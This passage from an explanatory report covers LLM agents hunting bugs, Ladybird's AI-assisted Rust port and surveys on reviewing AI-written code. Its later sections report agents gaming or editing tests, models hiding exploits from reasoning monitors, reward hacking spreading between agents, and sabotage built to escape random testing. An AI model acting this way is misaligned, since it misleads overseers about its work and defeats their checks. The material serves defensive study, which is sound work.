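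The researchers ran the agent, using Claude Opus 4.1, on 933 modules from 100 packages. It wrote 984 bug reports, with at least one for 84% of the modules. The same model then scored the reports, and two of the researchers reviewed 50 drawn at random from the top-scoring 80%. They judged 28 of the 50 to be real bugs, but only 16 to be both real and worth reporting. Because the sample is small, the true share of real bugs could plausibly be from 42% to 70%.

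The two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the reports. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Maaz and colleagues point out that judging such reports properly requires expertise in each package.

They sent five of the more interesting bugs to maintainers, who merged patches for three. One was in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work. A function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative ones, because it lost precision when subtracting nearly equal numbers. Another bug involved a function that should have split a dictionary into chunks but returned the first chunk over and over. The agent caught this by checking that the chunks combined to form the original dictionary.

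The maintainers of dateutil, a date library, disagreed with the agent. The agent had tested whether Easter always falls on a Sunday, and the library's `easter` function failed in various years. But the function can give the date in the Julian calendar, while Python works out weekdays as if every date were Gregorian, so a correct Julian date can fail the test. The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended, though they agreed that it was confusing.

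The agent cost $5.56 in model fees per report, which Maaz and colleagues convert to $9.93 per real bug. The second figure holds only if real bugs are as common in the lowest-scoring fifth of the reports, which nobody sampled, as in the rest. If that fifth contained none, the cost would be $12.41. The cost per bug worth reporting would be at least $17.

These figures exclude the reviewers' time. If a knowledgeable person needed half an hour per report, reviewing all 984 would take 492 hours, compared with the 137 hours the agents ran.

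Better scoring can shorten the list of reports to read. Under revised criteria, the model gave 21 reports full marks, and the researchers judged 18 of them to be real bugs. But the earlier sample suggests that the top 80% of reports contained about 440 real bugs, so a maintainer who read only those 21 reports would miss nearly all of the bugs.

### Ten programs in five domains

Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs. Most take input in a particular language or format, such as database queries, configuration files or C code, so the agent had to generate text that the program would accept. The researchers wrote a little code to start each kind of program and collect its output, which took about half an hour per domain. The agent wrote all the generators and properties.

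They gave the agent one feature at a time, 742 in all, and blocked its access to the internet and to each project's history so that it couldn't look up known bugs. They then reported 180 bugs:

| Domain | Reported | Confirmed and new | Duplicates | Rejected | Pending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep learning libraries | 50 | 30 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Engines that run language models | 66 | 8 | 36 | 1 | 21 |
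| Databases | 32 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 26 |
| System software | 18 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Compilers | 14 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 180 | 65 | 44 | 3 | 68 |

Maintainers had fixed 23 of the 65 new bugs. The 44 duplicates were also real bugs, but someone else had already reported them. The researchers counted a duplicate only if its first public report came after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have been repeating a report from that data. Most of the duplicates were in vLLM and SGLang, two engines that run language models.

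The rejection rate of 3 in 180 is much lower than in the earlier result, where reviewers dismissed 22 of 50 reports. The difference comes largely from how the failures were sorted. In a separate experiment on the same ten programs, the agent's tests produced 627 distinct failures. Two of the researchers examined a random 30 and judged nine (30%) to be real bugs. The other tests were wrong about what the program should do, and some required behaviour that the documentation left open.

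Before reporting anything, Naziri and colleagues had another AI agent discard the failures it judged to be false alarms and merge those with the same cause. They then read the remaining candidates themselves, reproduced each bug on the program's newest version, and wrote a short demonstration for the maintainers. The 2% rejection rate describes only the reports that passed these checks, and 68 of them still had no answer. Nobody reviewed the failures the agent discarded, so some may have been real bugs.

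### Why fuzzers reached more code

Naziri and colleagues compared the agent's tests with several existing fuzzers specialised for compilers or databases, over 12 hours. On the compilers GCC and Clang, the tests reached 73% to 79% as many branches (points where code can go one way or another) as the best fuzzer, MetaMut. On the PostgreSQL database, they reached 85% as many as the best fuzzer for that database.

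One reason is that the agent's tests concentrated on 30 features of each program, while the fuzzers could exercise the whole program. MetaMut also started from existing programs and altered them. On the deep learning library PyTorch, where every tool had to test the same 50 functions, the agent's tests covered more branches than either fuzzer.

MetaMut found 23 compiler crashes and the agent's tests found four, with none in common. But the compiler fuzzers detect only crashes, and the database fuzzer detects only crashes and violations of one fixed relationship between queries. Of the 180 bugs the researchers reported, only 24 were crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. The other 156 were wrong results, which a fuzzer could trigger many times without reporting anything.

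One of the wrong results came from cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. The last of the five time fields on each line of its configuration file is the day of the week. According to the manual, `*/2` in that field means every second day starting from Sunday, so a job shouldn't run on a Monday. The agent wrote its own 92-line model of the manual's rules and compared it with the times that cronie's `cronnext` command prints. For a period that started on a Sunday, `cronnext` also listed midnight on Monday. The program ran normally and its output looked reasonable.

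An estimated 78% of the agent's tests checked a property stated in documentation. Some documented behaviour is still hard to test because the program never shows it. The cronie manual explains which lines are settings and which are jobs, but cronie doesn't report how it has read a line. The agent worked around this with a test that wrote 1,000 settings, the most cronie allows, and then added the line in question. If cronie reported an error, it had read the line as another setting.

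Other tests could pass even when the code had a bug. A PostgreSQL test discarded every query that the server refused, so it could not detect a server that wrongly refused a valid query. For one PyTorch function, the agent found and reported a failure, then changed the test to stop generating the inputs that caused it. The finished test could no longer detect the failure, so only the report recorded it.

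### Internet standards and their edges

Network protocols are good candidates for differential testing because several teams usually implement the same written standard. Singha, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *CornerCase*, tested 38 implementations of five protocols, including those for web pages, email and domain names. Their tool works through a standard in four steps:

1. GPT-5 reads it one section at a time and copies out every sentence that restricts what a program may send.
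2. For each rule, the model writes inputs that only just obey it and inputs that only just break it.
3. The tool runs every input on all the implementations of that protocol.
4. It records any input on which at least two implementations behave differently.

For example, the email standard requires servers to accept mail for `<postmaster>` even without a domain name. One test uses that address, and another uses `<postmaster@>`, which the server should refuse.

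Breaking the standard down first exposed many more disagreements. For email, the full method found 526, compared with 20 when the model read the entire standard and wrote tests in one go.

A disagreement does not show which program is wrong, or that any of them is. Some disagreements came from how the researchers had set up a server, and others from standards that allow more than one behaviour. GPT-5 scored each disagreement by how likely it was to be a real bug. This reduced the 526 email disagreements to 84, and grouping those that tested the same rule left 54. Across all five protocols, 1,059 disagreements were reduced to 144 candidates. People inspected these and reported 42 bugs, of which developers had acknowledged 26 and fixed 18. One bug can cause many disagreements, so finding 42 bugs from 1,059 disagreements does not mean that 96% were false alarms.

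In one confirmed bug, when the web server h2o received an address containing an encoded null byte, it redirected the browser to the same address with a slash on the end, which produced the same reply again. In another, the email tool Mailpit let a client begin a second message before finishing the first, which the standard forbids. Each command in that test was valid by itself, so checking commands individually would have missed the bug.

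The method can miss faults that all the implementations share. Three of the ten domain-name servers returned part of an answer without marking it as incomplete. If the other seven had done the same, the method would have found no difference to record. It can also miss rules that a standard implies but never states. Singha and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a serious 2014 vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL, in which a message's stated length could exceed its actual length.

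Singha and colleagues conclude that working out what the disagreements mean now takes the most effort. The other two bug hunts suggest the same. In all three, a language model made the first selection, the researchers spent their time on what was left, and maintainers who knew the software made the final decision.

### Ladybird's JavaScript compiler

A bug hunt examines code that is already in use, so a missed bug leaves the code no worse. A project that uses checks to decide whether to adopt new code takes a bigger risk, because a missed bug could be adopted with it.

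Ladybird is a web browser that its developers are writing from scratch, originally in C++. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026), the project's founder, describes moving part of its JavaScript engine to Rust. That part reads a script, builds a tree of its structure, and turns the tree into bytecode, the simple instructions that the engine carries out. Kling used two AI coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, to produce about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, and estimates that the work would have taken several months by hand.

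Kling decided what to port and in what order, and steered the tools with hundreds of small prompts. Several models then reviewed the result for mistakes. But the main evidence that the code was right came from comparing the Rust version's output with the C++ version's. Kling required the trees and bytecode to be identical, byte for byte.

That required some preparation, since the C++ compiler numbered local variables differently from one run to the next and could produce different output for the same program. According to the project's change log, mirrored on remotebranch.eu (2026), Kling first made the numbering consistent, because identical output would make errors much easier to find. The Rust code also copied the C++ code's patterns, including how it assigned storage to values, and Kling acknowledges that a Rust programmer wouldn't normally write it that way.

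Ladybird's February newsletter (2026) reports that both versions produced identical bytecode on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard test suite for JavaScript, and on 12,461 of the project's own tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side. Comparing bytecode was stricter than the checks used by most of the C-to-Rust translators described earlier, because bytecode specifies everything the engine will do and those checks often covered only part of the output.

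### What turned up afterwards

The Rust version became part of Ladybird on 24 February 2026, and the change log records several faults that developers fixed over the next seven weeks:

| Fixed | Fault | Why the comparison did not prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 February | Nested brackets could take exponential time to read | The output was the same |
| 25 February | Crash on a regex inside a class definition | Probably no test contained one |
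| 25 February | Crash if the engine reclaimed memory while compiling certain scripts | The crash depended on timing |
| 8 March | Parts of an expression used values from the wrong moment | The C++ version had the fault |
| 31 March | Crash on an empty string passed from Rust to C++ | Kling had removed the comparison |
| 12 April | Crash on some text with non-English characters | Kling had removed the comparison |

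It is unclear whether the last two faults came from the port or from later changes. One of them crashed the browser when it loaded Ladybird's own GitHub page.

The fault with nested brackets resembles the slow regexes in earlier sections. In JavaScript, an opening bracket can begin either an ordinary group, as in `(a=0)`, or a function's inputs, as in `(a=0) => a`. The parser first treated the bracket as the start of a function's inputs, and if it found no arrow after the closing bracket, it went back and read everything again as a group. Each level of nesting doubled the work, so the parser could read the innermost part of an expression with $n$ levels about $2^n$ times, which is more than a billion times for thirty levels.

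The C++ parser avoided this by recording where it had already failed to find a function, but the translation lacked this step. Kling added the step on the day the port went in, according to the log on remotebranch.eu. Given enough time, the two versions would have produced the same output on every such script, so comparing their output could not expose the problem. Kling had also checked speed on the project's usual benchmarks, which showed no slowdown.

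Until Kling fixed it on 1 March, the side-by-side mode compared only the bytecode for the outermost level of each script, according to remotebranch.eu. Ladybird compiles most functions only when a script first calls them, and the mode did not compare the bytecode at that point. Much of a typical website's code is inside functions, so browsing in this mode had tested less than Kling's announcement implied. The tests still ran many functions and checked their results. It is unclear whether the bytecode comparison on the two test suites also missed these functions.

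The 8 March fixes corrected faults in the reference program. If `a` is 1, the expression `a + (a = 2)` should give 3, because JavaScript reads the left side before it changes `a`. A compiler that doesn't save the old value gives 4. A contributor found one such fault because Volkswagen's German website didn't work properly, then asked a language model for related test cases, which exposed three more, according to remotebranch.eu.

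These faults were in the C++ code, and presumably in the Rust version too, since Kling had built it to match. He had fixed a similar mistake in the C++ compiler only weeks earlier, which showed that the reference could be wrong. Copying such mistakes may be the right choice for a port, because it keeps the translation separate from the repairs, and any difference between the versions then points to a translation error.

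The fault fixed on 12 April shows that a crash can depend on very specific input. The Rust code separated the first two bytes from the rest to convert text such as "0x1F" to a number. A character such as "€" takes up three bytes, and Rust stops the program if it tries to split a character. The fix on remotebranch.eu included tests for such text.

### How far one port can be generalised

Ladybird had advantages that few projects share. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, says that a test suite as good as test262 makes a port of this size far more feasible, and that a trusted program to compare with makes it "much more of a safe bet". Most new software has neither. Kling also chose a fairly self-contained part of the browser to port first and knew the original code well enough to say what the Rust version should look like.

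Kling also chose to publish the result. Teams that abandon a port have less reason to write about it, so published successes are weak evidence of how often the approach works. Nobody ported the same code by hand for comparison, so the six entries in the table might be more or fewer faults than a careful programmer would have introduced over several months. The table also includes only the faults that somebody noticed.

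On 19 March, Kling removed the comparison mode and the C++ parser, on the grounds that the Rust version had been compared extensively. The old compiler was about 20,000 lines long, according to Ladybird's March newsletter, and keeping it would have meant making every later change twice. But after that, developers could no longer check changes to the compiler against the original.

The same newsletter describes Ladybird's new regex engine, which the developers could not check in the same way. They designed it from scratch in Rust instead of translating the old one. It analyses each regex before producing bytecode, so its bytecode was never meant to match the old engine's. Instead, they imported the regex tests from V8 and WebKit, the projects behind the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Safari. These tests reflect what those teams know about how regex engines fail, but they cover only the cases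 the teams wrote down. The new engine runs one regex benchmark about six times faster than the old one.

Ladybird has since moved much more of the browser to Rust. It reports moving its style and layout systems in July and the code that reads style sheets in August. Kling (2026), in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, had announced on 5 June that only maintainers would add code from then on. In a passage that Willison quotes, Kling argues that it doesn't matter whether someone typed the code by hand, as long as whoever introduces it decides that it belongs in the browser and answers for the consequences.

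## Oversight at scale: review volume and code that games its tests

Kling could vouch for Ladybird's new compiler because he had directed the work in small steps and could compare the result with an older program. Most teams that use AI coding tools have no such program, and the tools produce more and more code for them to approve.

### How much code arrives, and who reads it

In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 979 developers estimated that AI had generated or helped with 42% of their code, up from 6% in 2023. According to Blake's *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (2026), Google reported in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new production code, with engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn. It is unclear how closely the engineers read this code. The 55% pass rate on security checks in Blake's headline comes from a 2025 report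 by the security company Veracode on AI-generated code in general, not Google's code specifically.

The most detailed recent figures on review come from the *AI Code Review Report 2026*, for which LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the work. Kerner (2026) reported the results on 24 November in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. Many of the questions concern pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers submit for review before they are merged into the shared code.

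| What respondents reported | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Pull requests per developer have risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools | 50% |
| Pull requests have grown larger | 67% |
| Developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it | 82% |
| They understand the intent of the code, but not every detail | 58% |
| They mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests | 11% |
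| The organisation relies on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote | 47% |
| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's wider effects | 18% |
| The organisation tracks defects that reach production | 22% |

Manual review is therefore still normal, but it often goes no further than understanding what the code is meant to do. The plan behind the date regex was sound, so a reviewer who understood only the plan would have approved a pattern that rejects most real dates.

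ITPro reports that 96% of respondents to Sonar's survey did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet fewer than half said they reviewed it before committing it. This may still be consistent with the 82%, because developers could skip review before committing code, which only saves a version of it, and review it before merging, which makes it part of the shared project.

TestMu AI (2026), which sells testing tools, reports that 81% of software teams have merged AI-written code they didn't fully understand, and that only 41% run automated checks on AI-written code before merging it. If both figures describe the same teams, at least 40% of them have merged AI-written code they didn't fully understand and don't routinely run automated checks on such code before merging.

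Vendors paid for nearly all of these surveys, and each survey tends to find a problem that its sponsor's product would help with. In the survey that CodeRabbit sponsored, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools, in which the main bottleneck had moved to debugging, comprehension and maintenance. A survey by Tricentis, a testing company, found that six in ten organisations release untested code. That share had barely changed since 2025, but Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *60% of Global Organizations Deploying Untested Code Despite AI Advancements* reports that organisations mostly called it accidental in 2025 and now do it knowingly, with 30% citing a volume of AI-generated code too large to test fully.

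The surveys consistently show that code is arriving faster than teams can check it. That seems safe to believe, but the exact percentages are less reliable. Even a random sample of 377 responses would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

### The dispute over unread code

Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming manual *Clean Code*, said in a post on 23 July 2026 that he did not read any of the code his agents wrote, because he would lose their productivity if he did. He constrained the agents with a harness of unit tests, scenario tests, coverage targets, planted bugs and other measures, which he said gave him "very high confidence in the code they produce". Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, quotes the post and adds that Martin has since "walked back on his harness use", though that doesn't necessarily mean Martin went back to reading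 all the code.

Part of the case for giving up on full reading is that people can't review code as fast as it can be produced with AI. In *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, Depierre (2026) summarises research as showing that a careful review should last at most an hour and cover at most 400 lines. Depierre guesses that most people can manage about two such sessions a day. At that rate, one reviewer would need 31 working days to read the 25,000 lines of Ladybird's compiler, which Kling produced in two weeks. Even at five sessions a day, which Depierre considers an extreme, reading the code would take longer than writing it did.

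Unlike Martin, Depierre concludes that if AI-written code needs careful review and people can't review much of it, the tools can't speed up programming by nearly as much as their users think. This is a good objection to anyone who promises to read everything, but a weaker one to someone who intends to rely on other evidence. It also applies to code that people write, since a team that held its own work to this standard would face the same limit. Depierre adds that people reviewing AI-written code may find fewer defects while feeling surer that they found them all, but calls the evidence tentative. Kaufman and Murali's experiment is consistent with the claim about confidence, since their programmers were about as confident when the assertion in front of them was wrong as when it was right.

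Seemann first responded to Martin by asking how anyone could know that unread code was correct. He then reconsidered, because reading code had never been foolproof either. In his view, software engineering comes down to making falsifiable predictions about a program, which in principle doesn't require a person to read the source. Tests can still miss errors that nobody thought to test for. But an automated process only has to do better than the one it replaces, and Seemann doesn't say that it already does.

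Few organisations could tell if it did, because comparing the two processes requires counting the defects that get past each. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents reported that their organisations track such defects.

Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, cites a 2013 study in which Microsoft researchers classified 570 code review comments. Developers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but only 14% of the comments were about defects. The others passed on knowledge, suggested better approaches or maintained the team's habits. Counting comments understates the value of one that prevents an outage. Still, a team that replaces review with tests also loses the benefits of the other 86%, such as explaining to a new colleague why the parser rejects the year 0000.

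Osmani also reports results from Anthropic, where an automated reviewer examines nearly every pull request. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, but that figure could stay low even if the reviewer missed most bugs. In a retrospective analysis, the company estimated that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. This estimate is closer to measuring the share of bugs the reviewer catches, but it covers only bugs that had already reached users, so it doesn't show whether people or the software find more bugs overall.

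Osmani, who discloses helping to build a tool that writes code, argues that nobody needs to read every line, but every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to release it. How much review a change needs depends on how hard it is to check work nobody has read and to undo a failure the checks miss. A misaligned button is easy to fix. Damage from RustMap's faulty compression program may be permanent, because the program alters bytes as it writes them, and the archive may be the only copy by the time anyone notices.

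This seems the most workable of the four positions, but it requires a team to know which changes are risky. In LeadDev's survey, 68% said reviewers do not consistently know this. Size is a poor guide to risk, as the part of a regex that took down Stack Overflow was twelve characters long. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that he would sort changes by how they could fail and how far the damage would spread. Anything affecting payments, permissions, database structure or interfaces shared between teams would go to an engineer who owns that area.

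Accountability is also unsettled. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of those who answered, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. Seemann expects courts to hold whoever signed off on a release responsible, however the software was made, because a judge can sentence that person but not a language model. Making someone accountable doesn't make them better at finding faults.

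### What a pass is worth once the code has been fitted to it

Martin was confident because his agents had to get through all his constraints. This is also the method's weak point, because a check is less informative when the code's author has been working to pass it.

Ordinary persistence is enough to cause this. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. On an easy task each attempt has a 70% chance of being correct, and on a hard one 5%. The team's test accepts every correct program and, by luck, 20% of wrong ones. If $q$ is the chance that an attempt is correct, a program that passes is correct with probability

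$$\frac{q}{q + 0.2\,(1-q)},$$

which is 92% for an easy task and 21% for a hard one. When the agent gets a single attempt, most hard tasks fail the test and the team knows to look at them. When it writes fresh programs until one passes, every hard task eventually passes too, and about four in five of those passes are wrong.

| How the agent uses the test | Tasks that pass | Passing programs that are correct |
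| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 50% | 75% |
| Fresh attempts until one passes | 100% | 56% |
| One attempt, and the agent alters the test if it fails | 100% | 38% |

The second row involves no cheating. Real agents usually differ from this model because they see which inputs failed. They can fit the next attempt to those inputs, which lets more wrong programs through, but they can also use the information to fix real mistakes. In the third row, the result carries no information, because 38% is just the share of first attempts that were correct.

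Agents can also game measures of the tests themselves. Martin's constraints included planted bugs, and an agent can score very well on them by writing tests that expect whatever the program currently outputs. Such tests catch almost any planted bug, since nearly every one changes the output, but they miss every fault the program already has. An agent can also write such tests innocently, by deriving the expected outputs from the code.

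Monitoring an AI system's reasoning can fail in this way as well. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to watch another for attempts to pass tests without doing the task. The monitor caught 95% of the attempts when it could read the model's written reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions and outputs. The researchers then used the monitor's verdicts in training, reducing the model's reward when its reasoning revealed an attempt. After too much of this training, the model still exploited tests but no longer revealed it in its reasoning.

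### How often agents exploit their tests

Exploitation of tests is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because a passing program may simply be correct. *ImpossibleBench*, published by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini in October 2025, avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the written task. One version changes an expected result so that a program can pass only by departing from the task description. On repairs to real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of these impossible tasks.

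The 76% is how often GPT-5 passed a test it could not pass honestly, in tasks designed to tempt it. Most real tests can be passed honestly, so the figure does not measure how often GPT-5 would game tests in ordinary work. Developers also often treat tests as the more exact statement of what they want, so an agent that followed the test over the description may have made a defensible choice, at least if it said so.

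METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the behaviour on tasks that did have honest solutions. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, reported that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on one set of research engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR suspected that part of the difference arose because the model could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. Newer models have replaced both o3 and GPT-5, so the rates are out of date, but a forty-fold difference for a single model suggests that no single figure describes how often a model cheats, because the rate depends heavily on the task and on how much of the check the model can see.

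Whether an agent cheats also depends on what other agents do. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, published in November 2026. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

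The last comparison would be weak evidence by itself, since neighbouring agents might cheat for a shared reason. The experiments that exposed agents to a teammate's cheat make contagion the likelier explanation. A low cheating rate measured on single agents may therefore not stay low when a team has many agents working together. A rejected shortcut can also do harm if other agents can still read about it in a shared log.

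### Tests the agent has not seen

A program fitted to particular inputs should fail on others, so the obvious safeguard is to hide some tests from the agent. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests brought the rate of exploitation close to zero. This partly follows from the benchmark's design, because an agent can't match a contradictory test it can't see. Hiding the tests also made agents worse at the solvable versions of the tasks, where seeing a failure helps. Read-only access kept most of that benefit and stopped agents from editing the tests, though they could still write code that worked only for the tests they had read.

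Held-out tests also find many faults that involve no cheating. In the 2025 paper *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu ran the projects' full test suites on patches that had passed the benchmark's selected tests. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed. Such a failure doesn't show whether the agent exploited the visible tests or overlooked something, but the team has to fix the code either way.

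Hidden tests may help less than one would expect in detecting deliberate exploitation. *EvilGenie*, a benchmark from November 2025, gave agents programming problems in a setting where cheating was easy, then compared several ways of catching it. A language model that read the code was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved on it only slightly. But those problems were short, and Zhong and colleagues' model-based monitors caught 86% to 89% of exploits on short problems and only 42% to 65% on the larger software projects. Code gets harder to read as it grows, for models as well as for people, while a hidden test takes the same effort to run whatever the code's length.

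A failing test input is no longer hidden once a team returns it to the agent for repair, and after enough rounds the agent has been fitted to the whole set. Generating new inputs each time avoids memorised answers. For a final estimate of the failure rate, the team should use inputs that were not used in any repair, and use them only once. If 300 independent inputs produce no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1% on the failure rate for inputs of that kind. Hassnain's survey of C-to-Rust translators found that few developers report results on held-out inputs.

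### A different checker

Hiding the inputs doesn't help if the agent can rewrite the program that compares the answers. The agent that writes the code therefore shouldn't be able to change the tests, the scoring or the settings that determine whether a failure blocks the merge. A team can verify this by checking permissions, without judging anyone's honesty. If a test needs changing, the agent can propose the change and a person can review it separately. The change will usually be far shorter than the code.

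Separating the two roles also affects the tester's judgement. Without written rules, Haeri and Ghelichi's tester missed every fault once it had seen the faulty code. Paul Nashawaty, an industry analyst, told Kerner he would not rely on the agent that generated the code to be its final validator. Yet 47% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations have agents review code that those same agents wrote.

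Using a different model as the reviewer helps, but it is unclear how much. The voting experiments found that different models often make the same mistakes, and Vaid's results suggest that a reviewing agent may copy bad behavior from the agent it reviews if it can see that agent's work. Giving the reviewer its own copy of the requirements and withholding the author's explanations reduces what it can copy.

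Human supervision of an AI reviewer can be lopsided too. In LeadDev's survey, 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This catches false alarms, but nobody verifies the changes the tool didn't flag, which contain all the bugs it missed. Sorting the alarms already takes much of the time people have for checking.

### Grading the checkers, and reading a sample

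Planting bugs in code and counting how many are caught can measure how much a reviewer misses, whether the reviewer is a test suite, a model or a person. The share of planted bugs that Hassnain's comparison scripts caught varied widely from one system to the next, so the catch rate should be measured for each system rather than assumed. The agent under review must not plant the bugs, because it could then game the score.

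*ImpossibleBench* suggests a companion test for the agent that writes the code, rather than for the checker. A team could occasionally include a task whose tests contradict its description. The agent should report the contradiction. If it passes the tests instead, its passes on other tasks deserve less trust. However, a capable model may recognise such a task as a trap and behave better on it than on real work.

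People can also read a random sample. Suppose that a team merges 1,000 changes a week, that 1% of them exploit a test, and that a careful reader recognises half of those. If people read 50 changes a week, the chance that they find at least one exploit is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.5)^{50} \approx 22\%.$$

For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 600 changes, which takes 12 weeks at 50 changes a week. Reading 50 changes already takes 12.5 hours, at 100 lines per change and 400 lines an hour. Sampling is therefore a poor way to stop a particular bad change, but it is a much better way to estimate how common bad changes are, particularly among those that a team has classed as safe and nobody otherwise reads.

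CodeRabbit's own practice is close to this. Gill told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes ship without human review, and that the company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. An engineer who ships risky changes without asking for a review has to go through a human reviewer until their defect record improves. But the record contains only defects that somebody noticed. Reviewing a random sample of changes would also find some that nobody had noticed, and an author couldn't avoid being sampled by splitting a large change into several that look harmless. Vaid's finding suggests that, if exploitation spreads between agents, a reviewer who finds one case should next check the work of other agents that shared a project with the one responsible.

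### Faults placed where tests will not look

Random testing is well suited to finding accidental faults. A programmer or model that forgets a pair of brackets hasn't chosen the fault with the test's inputs in mind. The rule of three depends on this, because it treats the failure rate $p$ as fixed without regard to the test. Someone who knows the input generator can choose a fault for which $p$ is zero, and no number of random tests will find it.

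Most of the exploitation in these experiments falls well short of deliberate sabotage. An agent that only needs to pass the visible tests doesn't need its program to work on other inputs, so the program tends to fail on ordinary new ones, and fresh random tests have a good chance of catching it. A saboteur would make the program work on every input that anyone is likely to try and fail on one value that only the saboteur knows. Hidden random inputs are almost useless against this. Checking the test suite with planted bugs is almost useless too, because the suite can catch every small accidental change and still never try that value.

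The remaining methods don't depend on luck. If someone added one more alternative to the repaired date regex, a particular string of eight lowercase letters, testing with random strings would almost certainly miss it, but an exact comparison of the new pattern with the old one would reveal it immediately. A person reading the two versions side by side would probably notice it too, even without understanding the leap-year branch, because a date pattern shouldn't contain a word. For a parser of several thousand lines, exact comparison isn't generally possible, and the odd line is much easier to overlook. The team can still limit what the parser can do when it fails, for instance by running it without access to the network or other people's files, and that limit holds whichever input triggers the fault.
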